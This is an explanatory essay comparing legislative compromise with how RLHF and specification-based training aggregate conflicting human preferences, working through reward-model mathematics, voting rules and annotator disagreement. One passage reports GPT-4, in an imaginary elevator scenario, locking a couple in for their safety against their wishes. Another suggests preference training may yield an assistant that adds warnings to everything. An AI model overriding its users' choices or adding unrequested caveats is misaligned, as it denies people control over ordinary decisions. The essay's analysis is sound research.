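# What legislative compromise suggests about aggregating conflicting preferences in AI training

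## What do passing a law and training an AI on human preferences have in common?

Passing a law and training an AI on human preferences are both forms of preference aggregation, which is any procedure that turns many people's differing preferences into one ranking, rule or behaviour. A legislature does this when several hundred members who want different things pass one text that binds everybody. Companies that train AI models such as ChatGPT or Claude do it when they collect many people's judgments about how a model should answer and use them to train a single model.

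Lawmaking and AI training handle disagreement differently. Legislators bargain, and they can write a text that opponents will both vote for by using devices such as vague wording, exceptions, expiry dates and definitions left for someone else to supply later. In AI training, a formula usually combines people's judgments, and those people never meet.

### From bill to applied statute

In the United States, a bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and, in most cases, get the president's signature. Few bills can become law with only the votes of people who agree about everything. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law review article, describes the coalitions behind American financial statutes as temporary. They form around the ideas and contacts of particular politicians and advocates, and reach a vote through a long series of compromises. Some break up while the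 bill is still under debate. By the time a statute takes effect, the coalition that passed it may no longer exist, and its members may never have agreed on what the text requires.

The text then goes to people who did not write it. Often an agency applies it first, through regulations and decisions in individual cases. Those who lose under the agency's reading can sue, and a court settles the meaning. This happened in the U.S. Supreme Court case *FRS v. Dimension Financial Corp* (1986). The Bank Holding Company Act defined a bank as an institution that makes commercial loans and takes deposits that the depositor has a legal right to withdraw on demand. Some firms offered accounts that worked like checking accounts but kept a seldom-used right to require notice before a withdrawal. The Federal Reserve Board rewrote its regulation to cover deposits payable on demand "as a matter of practice".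 The Court rejected the new definition because a practice is not a legal right and the Board had no power to repair flaws it saw in the statute. Congress then changed the definition in 1987.

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now interpret the text for themselves, though they may still learn from the agency's view and must respect any discretion the statute gives the agency.

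### From comparisons to a model's behaviour

The best-known way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys it as a kind of voting. RLHF has three steps.

A company first collects comparisons by showing annotators a prompt and two possible answers and asking them to pick the better one. Together, the annotators see only a tiny part of what users will later ask.

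Engineers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to any prompt a score, written r. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one answer is preferred depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is predicted to have an even chance of preferring either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B. Taken alone, that comparison gives A a lead of about 0.4. A would get the same lead if every annotator were unsure and chose A six times out of ten, so the score doesn't show whether annotators disagree with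 each other or are each undecided. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that aggregation determines which interpretations remain visible to the learning system.

The last step trains the policy, which is the model's rule for choosing answers, given as a probability for each answer to each prompt. Training moves probability towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps the model near its earlier behaviour. If developers make the penalty weak, a small lead in score can move a great deal of probability. (Under ideal conditions the scores rank answers as the Borda rule does, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative.)

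A second route starts from a specification, a document of principles or rules that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls its version a constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original method worked. Developers wrote a list of principles. A model answered troublesome prompts, and a copy of it criticised each answer against one principle drawn at random. The model then revised the answer. After a few rounds of this, the developers trained a new model on the revisions. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and a judge model picked the one in each pair that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. A judge model is any AI model that supplies the training signal by deciding whether an answer complies with a written rule. Here, its picks replaced human comparisons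 in the reinforcement learning that followed.

He et al. compare the stages of AI training to the functions of American government. Writing the principles corresponds to legislation, judging answers to adjudication, and updating the model to enforcement. They admit the comparison is rough, but it shows where disagreement enters. Even with a written specification, somebody has to choose the principles and settle the cases where they conflict, so the aggregation problem returns at the level of the principles, as Halpern et al. observe.

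### Value conflict and noise

When two annotators pick different answers, they may want different things, or one of them may have clicked carelessly. A value conflict is a disagreement that would remain if everyone had the same facts and made no mistakes. Noise is variation in people's answers that comes from slips, inattention or the lack of a settled opinion. Legislatures seldom have to separate the two. A member who votes no has usually argued the matter in public and has to face voters afterwards, so nobody treats the vote as a mistake. Standard RLHF instead treats disagreement as noise, assuming that there is one right score and that annotators observe it imperfectly.

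*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on two datasets with several judgments per pair of answers. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, they disagreed on about 39% of pairs, not counting pairs on which they had at most slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, the share was 24%. The researchers then read samples of the disagreements to find their causes, allowing more than one cause for each. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an unclear prompt played a part in 20% and 22%.

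So carelessness explains little of the disagreement, and deep moral dispute does not explain most of it either. A lasting preference for short answers counts as a value conflict under the definition above, but a user can deal with it by asking for a short answer. An unclear prompt does not count, since the dispute ends once everyone knows what the user meant. The cases most like legislation are about refusals, such as whether a model should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government.

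*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives a purer example from mental health, describing the disagreement among experts in safety testing as "framework-based and normative rather than demographic". More training or more careful reading would not obviously make such experts agree.

Human feedback also contains noise, which is more harmful than it sounds. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart, and attributed 25 to people having no opinion to report and 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the split doesn't show how much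 of all feedback reflects no opinion.

More troublingly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that in a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated material about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Either way, a developer who thinks of it as cleaning the data may be changing which annotators' views prevail.

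It may not be possible to separate value conflict from labeling error reliably. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and distinguishes systematic from random variation in each case. Value conflict is systematic, but so is the effect of a confusing interface. Asking people the same question twice identifies those who contradict themselves, but it doesn't reveal when two annotators consistently read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting, a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues stress. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) offers a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to discard noisy labels and keep systematic disagreement. On synthetic data, it recovers the true labels better than traditional methods. But the mental-health experts did not divide along demographic lines, so a method that looks for group patterns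 might well mistake their conflict for noise.

Outsiders can rarely check how a developer handled any of this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the makers of major models almost entirely stopped disclosing their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. It calls for them to publish each annotator's unmerged choices.

### Four drafting devices

Legislators who face a value conflict can fight it out and let the majority win. Or they can draft around it, and four devices for doing so recur:

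- Vague wording is text that its supporters can agree to while its application to disputed cases stays undecided. A US clean-air statute tells the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if its head finds this "appropriate and necessary".
- A carve-out is an explicit exception that frees a named group, place or case from a general rule. The Fair Labor Standards Act, which governs wages and hours, exempts certain domestic workers who provide companionship to people unable to care for themselves.
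- A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress gave its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ten years, and in September 2004 the ban lapsed.
- A delegated definition leaves the meaning of a key term for a named body to settle later. Nuclear operators must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define the phrase.

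A single provision can combine these devices. In *Loper Bright*, the U.S. Supreme Court cites the companionship exemption as an example of delegation, because the Secretary of Labor defines its terms. Each device also depends on a reversion point, which is whatever applies if no new decision is made. For the weapons ban, the reversion point was the earlier law, so opponents only had to wait for the ban to expire.

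### What fills the gaps

A statute can leave a disputed case undecided for years. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Loper Bright*, requires courts to decide legal questions "to the extent necessary to decision and when presented". If nobody sues, the question stays open, and both sides of the coalition that passed the statute can go on believing the text favours them.

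A policy can't leave a question open. It assigns probabilities to answers for every prompt, including prompts that nobody imagined during training, and refusals and requests for clarification are answers too. In RLHF, the reward model fills the gaps by extrapolating from the answers annotators saw to new answers, from the prompts they saw to new prompts, and from the annotators to all users. When training uses a specification, the judge model fills the gaps, and He and colleagues found that judge models often disagree about whether an answer complies with a rule.

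They also give an illustration with OpenAI's GPT-4, which they put in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. During a lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple wanted to go to the lobby, and the model locked them in for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that longer confinement risked doing more harm than good. Asimov's laws do not rank safety from infection against the freedom to leave an elevator, so the model supplied its own ranking and then reversed it.

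People who live under a vague statute also have to guess what it means before any court has ruled, and judges must decide the cases before them however unclear the text. The legal scholar Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, sees this as a strength of law, because ethicists can argue forever about whether to divert a runaway trolley, while each jurisdiction must eventually give an answer, "even if only ex post". The important difference is that a citizen's guess binds nobody else and a judge can overturn it and explain why, whereas training can build a model's guess into the answers that all its users receive, often without anyone knowing that it was a guess.

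### The case for copying law, and the case against

Three recent works propose law as a guide for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. They are not fully independent, since Boeglin and two members of He's team also co-wrote the third, which has seventeen authors.

He and colleagues note that vague drafting helps build a majority because each drafter can vote for the meaning they prefer. Legal systems can tolerate this ambiguity because other institutions narrow the meaning afterwards. Agencies issue detailed rules, courts follow precedent and can strike down text too vague to obey, and committee papers record what the drafters intended. Training on a specification lacks most of these mechanisms. He and colleagues recommend rewriting ambiguous rules and telling judge models which method of interpretation to use.

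*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys the wider field and distinguishes three uses of law. Developers can train systems to obey the law's content, borrow its methods of interpretation for unclear cases, or copy its structures, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. The argument for all three is mainly about process. Democratic legislatures make law in public, officials have to give reasons, precedent accumulates, and a later majority can amend the result. A company's specification usually has none of these features. Kolt and colleagues still claim only that legal alignment sets a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behaviour.

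Boeglin goes further and wants law to come first. Earlier writers treated law as a way to penalise badly aligned systems, and he would also use it to guide their training. He gives four reasons. Developers have to avoid liability anyway. Centuries of disputes have tested legal rules in practice. Statutes and decided cases provide many worked examples to train on. And in democracies, law has a better claim to legitimacy than any rival set of rules.

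Both works discuss the objections, which are serious. Law doesn't cover much that matters, and lawyers disagree about a good deal of the rest. Some laws are unjust. Legislators also wrote most laws for humans and expected only partial enforcement, so a machine that obeyed every rule perfectly could do harm, as a self-driving car might by keeping to the speed limit in a medical emergency. Boeglin replies that people should reform flawed laws for everyone, and that some set of norms has to guide AI in any case. He expects most AI systems to act as somebody's agent and to defer to that person where no law applies. This works tolerably for booking a hotel but less well when the user's wishes conflict with a stranger's, which is where value conflicts tend to be sharpest.

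The argument from legitimacy has a further weakness when applied to legislative compromise. A compromise is legitimate because of the procedure around it: elections, recorded votes, courts, and the chance to repeal. A company that copies a vague phrase into its specification does not also get that procedure. He et al. make a similar point when they write that the value of rigid rules or open standards depends on the institutions available to guard against misinterpretation. If they are right, the wording is the easy part to copy, and any counterpart in AI training should be judged by how much of the surrounding procedure it includes.

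### Four questions for every device

That test can consist of four questions written for this comparison. None of the works above proposes them as a set.

1. Can developers build the counterpart so that behaviour changes predictably? A sunset clause changes the law on a date that anyone can look up. A training method that borrows the name but has no checkable effect on answers is only a metaphor.
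2. Does a record of the disagreement survive? Congress leaves roll-call votes and committee reports. In RLHF, each annotator's separate choices would serve, and a single majority label would not.
3. Does the arrangement name someone to decide the disputed case? The nuclear statute names a commission. A judge model that applies a reading nobody chose does not meet this condition.
4. Can the losing side reopen the matter? Those who disliked the Supreme Court's reading of "bank" could take the dispute to Congress. Annotators in the minority have no comparable appeal, and may never learn that they lost.

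A counterpart in AI training that passes only the first question steers the model but hides the conflict. To manage the conflict, it also has to do reasonably well on the other three. Statutes don't automatically pass these tests either, since a vague phrase can become law with almost no record of what its supporters disagreed about.

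## How does standard preference training settle a disagreement?

Suppose a user asks for help designing a video game about overthrowing the US government, and 100 annotators compare three answers. Answer A helps without comment, answer B refuses, and answer C helps but adds a warning. Fifty-five annotators rank A over C over B, and the other 45 rank C over B over A. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but a reward model fit in the standard way can still score C highest.

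C wins because of the loss, the quantity that engineers minimize when they fit a reward model, without anyone having to decide that it should.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Write σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) of the choices between answers y and z will go to y. The loss adds up how badly the scores predict what annotators actually chose:

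L(r) = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred response scores one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Annotators who prefer A therefore push A's score up and C's down, those who prefer C do the opposite, and training settles on the scores at which these effects balance.

Halpern and colleagues show where that is under two idealised conditions. The developer has full data, meaning the exact share of the population that prefers each answer in every possible pair. And each answer has a free score, which can move without disturbing any other answer's score. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. The loss for one prompt is then

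L(r) = −average over y and z of [P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

where the average runs over answers drawn at random from the candidates. Now take a single answer y and raise its score slightly. Differentiating shows that the loss changes in proportion to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

At the lowest point of the loss this slope is zero, so

average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

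The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. Let f(t) be the average over z of σ(t − r(z)), so that the right side is f(r(y)). Because f is increasing and is the same function for every answer, one answer has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation in RLHF to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that developers end up with the Borda rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to aggregate preferences.

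In the video game example, A wins 55% of the votes against each of the other answers, so its Borda score is 0.55. C wins 45% against A and 100% against B, which averages to 0.725. B wins 45% against A and nothing against C, for 0.225. So C comes first. Solving the equations for the scores themselves puts C about 0.53 above A, and A about 0.99 above B. Those scores imply some odd predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
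|---|---|---|
| A against C | 55% | 37% |
| A against B | 55% | 73% |
| C against B | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, and the model predicts the wrong winner between A and C, but each answer's average win rate is right. For example, the model predicts that C gets 63% against A and 82% against B, which averages to 72.5%, C's true win rate. The fit must match each answer's average but can be wrong about any particular contest. Here the unanimous preference for C over B drives their scores far apart, and the best-fitting score for A lies between them.

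### Broadly acceptable, or merely bland?

There is a decent case for C, because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring "breadth of acceptability", and answers that divide people tend to score lower under it. A committee that wanted to keep all 100 annotators reasonably content might well choose C after a long discussion.

Others find this kind of result perverse. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Two rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red wins seven head-to-head votes, blue six and green two, so the Borda rule picks red although blue is the majority's favourite, an outcome the paper calls counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues also repeat an old complaint that the rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones that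 some people love and others hate. Such a rule could plausibly produce an assistant that attaches a warning to everything, though other parts of training could too.

The comparisons alone can't settle who is right, because they don't show how much anybody cares. If the 55 find the warning mildly annoying and the 45 think that helping without one is dangerous, C is the better choice by most standards. If the 55 find the warning insulting and the 45 hardly mind either way, A is better. The comparisons would be the same in both cases. Legislators can show how strongly they feel, for example by giving up something else they want in return for a vote, but an annotator who clicks on one of two answers can't.

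### How a narrow lead becomes a near certainty

Ranking the answers is only half of the settlement. The policy still has to turn scores into probabilities. If training reaches its ideal optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(β × r)

where β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the earlier model is weaker.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that the best-fitting score gap for a single pair of answers is the logarithm of the odds. If 55% of annotators prefer one answer and 45% prefer the other, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If both answers start with equal probability, the final odds are 55/45 raised to the power β. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split, giving the majority's answer 55% of the time. This rises to 73% at β = 5, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20. In the example with three answers, also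 starting from equal probabilities, the policy gives C more than 99% of the time at β = 10, though only 45 of the 100 annotators put it first.

Without the penalty, any lead, however small, gives the leading answer a probability of 100% (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*). If a slight shift in opinion changes which answer leads, the policy switches entirely to the new leader.

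The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the majority's answer only 10% of the time before training, the same score gap at β = 10 raises that to about 45%, so the minority's answer still appears more often. The answers users see therefore reflect the annotators' preferences, the model's earlier tendencies and a setting that an engineer chose, quite possibly for reasons unrelated to this dispute.

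When a legislature passes a bill by 55 votes to 45, the winners also get their text and the losers formally get nothing, but the expected margin has usually influenced that text before the vote. A sponsor who expects 55 votes and fears losing six of them has a reason to offer an exception or an expiry date. In RLHF, the margin affects only the size of the score gap, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, determines how strongly that gap shifts the model's outputs.

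### Taking the majority vote first

Before fitting a model, some developers collect several judgments on each pair of responses, treat the majority's choice as the correct label and discard the other judgments. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this deliberately.

This changes the voting rule. When every pair carries one majority label, an answer's win rate depends only on how many of its contests it wins, so the fitted scores rank answers by that number, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the video game example, A beats both other answers by 55 to 45, C beats only B, and B beats nobody. The winner therefore changes to A, even though the same 100 people have submitted the same rankings.

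This should appeal to anyone who thought C's victory perverse, but it makes a vote of 51 to 49 count for as much as a unanimous one. The method also makes the amplification worse. An and colleagues note that when the data show one answer always winning, no finite score gap fits best, so the gap keeps growing until something else in the training stops it. A 55 to 45 split that would have produced a gap of 0.20 is now treated the same as complete agreement, and the 45 who ranked A last have no effect on A's score.

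An and colleagues want developers to choose the rule deliberately. They designed smooth losses that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. In the example, that ranking is A, C, B, which contradicts 90 judgments, while C, A, B would contradict 100. They tested the losses in controlled synthetic experiments, which don't establish how well the losses would work in a large training run. Still, their work shows that developers can choose a rule other than Borda by changing the loss function.

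### A defence of ordinary RLHF

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training works well despite the usual criticism that it ignores majorities, because that criticism assumes several people label each pair of answers. Paying a second person to judge each pair would double the labeling bill, so in practice only one person judges most pairs. The share preferring one answer to the other is then always 0 or 1, as it is after a majority vote, and the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking.

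From this, Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF meets two standard tests, provided that every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label. It satisfies Condorcet consistency, meaning that if one answer beats every other head to head, it ranks first. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, meaning that if the majority's preferences across all pairs form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking.

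The theorem is correct, but it is about the majority of labels in the dataset, and with one label per pair, a single annotator decides each comparison. Suppose the developer in the video game example picks an annotator at random for each of the three comparisons. With probability 30%, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. With probability 45%, C beats A and comes first. In the remaining 25% of cases, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so all three answers get the same score. A would win a majority vote against either rival, but it comes first alone less than a third of the time.

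Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that cycles like that one create a further problem. All 100 annotators prefer C to B, yet a cycle in the labels gives B and C equal scores. Having one person judge everything doesn't help either. In the OpenAI procedure that the paper discusses, a labeller ranks between four and nine answers to the same prompt. If that person's ranking is consistent, the theorem guarantees only that the reward model will reproduce it, even if everyone else would have ranked the answers differently.

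A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so annotators' accidental choices tend to cancel out across prompts. This averaging probably recovers something close to the population's preference shares, and therefore the Borda ranking. The defence thus explains why RLHF can follow the labels that developers give it, but does less to show that those labels represent the majority of any group.

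### What the annotators get to compare

The full-data condition can change which answer wins. If the comparisons between B and C are removed from the video game example, A leads each of the others by 0.20 and wins. C had won because of those comparisons, the only ones on which all 100 annotators agreed, even though none of them involved A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concludes from a different three-answer example that what RLHF produces depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

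Near-duplicate answers cause trouble for a similar reason. If A and C are the only answers, A wins by 55 to 45. We can then add a third answer that is a copy of C with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers the clean version of C to the misspelt one, and each group ranks the two copies next to each other, so the rankings can be exactly those of the original example with the misspelt copy in place of B. C wins again. Its victory looked like a reasonable middle way when B was a refusal, but here it is an accident of adding a misspelt copy, even though the numbers are identical.

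Copies can change the result even when they have no flaws. Suppose the sample from the original example contains nine paraphrases of C and annotators have no average preference among them. A still wins 55% of its comparisons. Each version of C is now compared mostly with other versions of C, and its easy win over the refusal is only one of its ten comparisons, so its Borda score falls to 0.545. A now wins, although no annotator has changed their mind. Such duplicates are hard to avoid because developers draw the candidate answers from a model, and a model often gives the same answer in different words.

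Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Nine paraphrases then share roughly the weight that one answer would have had. The method provably keeps scores stable when someone adds a near-copy, but the proof assumes that people judge nearly identical answers in nearly the same way. That assumption fails if one copy has a mistake that everyone notices.

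It also needs a measure of which answers are close. If A and C share every word except the warning, a measure based on overall wording could treat them as near-duplicates, even though the warning is what the annotators disagree about. Before the votes are counted, somebody has to decide which differences matter. Legislatures face this problem when members fight over how to word an amendment and which version comes to the floor.

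### When everyone agrees and still loses

The other idealised condition, that each answer's score can be set independently, never holds in practice. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes every score from features of the text, using the same parameters. Changing one answer's score therefore changes others. As a result, the model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which no standard voting rule would allow.

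Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for the simplest case, in which each answer is represented by a list of numbers and its score is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model and training only the new layer on the comparisons. In their example, two camps rank six answers and agree on the order of only one pair, which the fitted model reverses. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses, and it holds even if the developer knows every annotator's full ranking.

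*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) has a smaller example that helps show what goes wrong, with one annotator and three answers that have two features each. With numbers chosen for convenience, the answers are J = (1, 0), K = (0, 0) and L = (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator weights the features 0.1 and 1, so J scores 0.1, L scores 0.009 and K scores 0. The annotator therefore prefers L to K.

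We can now fit a reward model whose two weights can have any direction but a fixed overall size. J differs from the other answers by about a whole unit on the first feature, so the two comparisons that involve J dominate the loss. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on the first feature, which gives L a score of about −0.01, below K. Because the overall size is fixed, fitting the large differences reduces the loss more than ranking K and L correctly would.

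Disagreement can create such a budget even if engineers don't impose one. If some annotators prefer J to K and others prefer K to J, a large gap between the two scores in either direction increases the loss, so training keeps the weights small. Disagreement about one feature can therefore overturn a judgment about another feature on which everybody agrees.

Taking majority votes first doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference in this setting. Their alternative first requires the model's ranking to match every unanimous preference. Among the rankings that the features still allow, it gives first place to the eligible answer with the most majority wins, then fills second place the same way, and so on. This satisfies unanimity and several majority tests. But it solves a series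 of small optimisation problems instead of minimising a single loss, so it does not fit easily into how engineers train reward models.

Hollender and Kraiczy looked for workable repairs. They show that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The failure can occur with only three annotators. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

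Changing the data works better, at least in theory. For weighted-sum rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly, all the differences have the same size, and at least two annotators want different things. Covering every direction evenly is not enough on its own. A developer can equalise the sizes by rescaling, but covering all directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these conditions, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable in this setting. If two groups value different features, the reward model must switch from one group's view to the other's when the split passes 50% to satisfy it, whereas many people would prefer something in between.

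Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and the counterexamples place the reversed pair very close together in the model's features. Large groups of annotators also seldom agree unanimously, so the failure matters more for training on a specification. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter, and when there are only a few principles, one answer will often beat another on all of them. A reward model could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic, contrary to every principle in the specification.

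Richer features would not simply restore the ideal of free scores either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to distinguish answers that people judge differently. The second comes from preferences that no single scale can express, such as a cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. Finer features reduce the first kind of error and tend to expose more of the second. On three real datasets, covering jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with moderately detailed features. A reward model with coarse features may therefore look more coherent partly because it can't represent what people disagree about.

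### A compromise without a record

Standard preference training reaches a compromise by favoring the answer that does well on average against the alternatives in the dataset, which is often one that few people mind. This can serve a minority better than a simple majority vote, as when the 45 cautious annotators got the warning they wanted without having to bargain for it.

But nobody agreed to this compromise. The 55 might have accepted the warning in return for something else, or they might have voted tactically. If they had falsely ranked the refusal above C, C's Borda score would have dropped to 0.45 and A would have won. Kim and colleagues prove that RLHF without the penalty fails even the loosest version of a rule that would tie what a group can gain by misreporting to its share of the population. Annotators who judge isolated pairs for an hourly wage probably don't misreport their preferences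 often. Legislators routinely vote tactically, but their colleagues know who they are and can punish them for it later.

The fitted scores also don't show that there were two camps. Kim and colleagues show that it is often impossible to work out from the pairwise shares alone how many people favoured each answer, even before training compresses the shares further. If half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse, every comparison splits 50 to 50. The same happens in a second population where half ranks B over A over C and the other half ranks them in reverse. B is everyone's second choice in the first population and A is in the second, so a mediator would suggest a different compromise to each, but the Borda rule produces the same three-way tie for both.

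Developers could keep some of this information with little extra effort. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. A developer who kept each person's choices could also fit separate rewards for different groups. A standard reward model holds only one score for each answer. In the video game example, C would have the highest score, and the scores would not show that 55 people had wanted A.

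## Why do legislatures pass wording whose meaning they have not agreed on?

Unlike the annotators in the video game example, legislators can leave a dispute open. They often do so on purpose by passing a phrase that two camps read differently, usually because a clearer phrase would lose votes. People disagree about whether this is a decent way to live with disagreement or a way to dodge responsibility, and the answer depends a lot on what happens after the vote.

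### Ambiguity, vagueness and oversight

A text is ambiguous if it has two or more definite readings. One federal education law required officials to disregard school districts whose spending per pupil was above the 95th percentile or below the 5th. This could mean the top and bottom 5% of districts, or the districts at each end that together teach 5% of the pupils. Each reading produces a different but exact list of districts.

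A text is vague if it has unclear borderline cases. Lawyers often illustrate this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The Congressional Research Service (2018) asks whether it would cover bicycles, pushchairs, golf carts, drones, an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The people who voted for the rule may have agreed about cars and never formed a view about golf carts, so the vagueness need not come from rival definitions of "vehicle".

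Drafters can leave a gap by oversight, whether the wording is ambiguous or vague. The education law may well be an example. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, list "percentile" alongside "charge" and "student" as words that have reached the Supreme Court, and doubt that drafters can often predict which words will be disputed.

Wording chosen as a compromise can be ambiguous, vague or both, but it can't be an oversight, because legislators have to know they disagree in order to compromise. Someone reading the finished statute usually can't tell whether a gap was a compromise or an oversight. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, quotes a passage from *Chevron* (1984), the decision behind the forty years of deference to agencies that ended with *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court listed three possible explanations for a gap in a clean-air statute.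 Congress may have wanted the agency's experts to decide, it may never have considered the question, or neither side may have been able to build a coalition, so both took their chances with the agency. The Court added that it did not matter which explanation was true. That may be right for a judge who only has to decide whether to defer to an agency, but only the third explanation involves a value conflict that legislators chose to leave open.

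### Agreeing on the words alone

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor calls compromises of this sort "tacitly acknowledged incomplete decisions". *Pragmatic Enrichment and Legal Interpretation (Part Two)*, a 2013 post about Marmor's work on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out the idea with two legislators, X and Y, who both vote for a text P that may or may not imply something further, Q. The wording of P is the same whether both legislators intend it to imply Q, only one of them does, or both intend to leave Q undecided.

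The wording of a law may not show whether its drafters agreed on what it meant. The Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, refers to rights "retained by the people" that the Constitution does not list. We can't tell from the text alone whether its drafters had a definite set of liberties in mind, disagreed about which liberties they meant, or left the question open.

In ordinary conversation, listeners use context to work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. If a dinner guest says "I've eaten", the host takes this to mean this evening, though the words would be true of anyone who had ever had a meal. This works because the host assumes that the guest wants to be understood. Marmor argues that legislators who are bargaining with each other don't always want to be understood. A judge who concludes from context that a statute implies something it doesn't state may therefore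 be siding with one group of legislators against another, or undoing a deal to leave the question open. On this view, the judge is making a moral or political choice, even if the judge presents it as a finding about language.

The disagreement must be "tacitly acknowledged" because X and Y have compromised only if both know that they read the text differently and vote for it anyway. If each wrongly believes that the other shares their reading, they have misunderstood each other.

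Grundfest and Pritchard (2002), in *Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders*, use uncertainty about the courts to explain why legislators vote for a text that a judge may later read their opponents' way. They argue that if judges reliably extracted the same meaning from deliberately unclear text, lack of clarity would no longer help legislators compromise, presumably because whoever expected to lose in court would vote no.

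Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose each camp gains 10 points if the courts adopt its reading and loses 8 if they adopt the other camp's, with the existing law counting as 0. A clear text gives one camp 10 and the other −8, so the losing camp votes no. Under an unclear text, a camp that puts its chance of winning in court at p expects

10p − 8(1 − p)

which is above zero when p is more than about 44%. If both camps regard the courts as a coin toss, both gain by voting yes. If everyone expects judges to favour X's camp nine times in ten, Y's camp expects to lose 6.2 points and the deal collapses.

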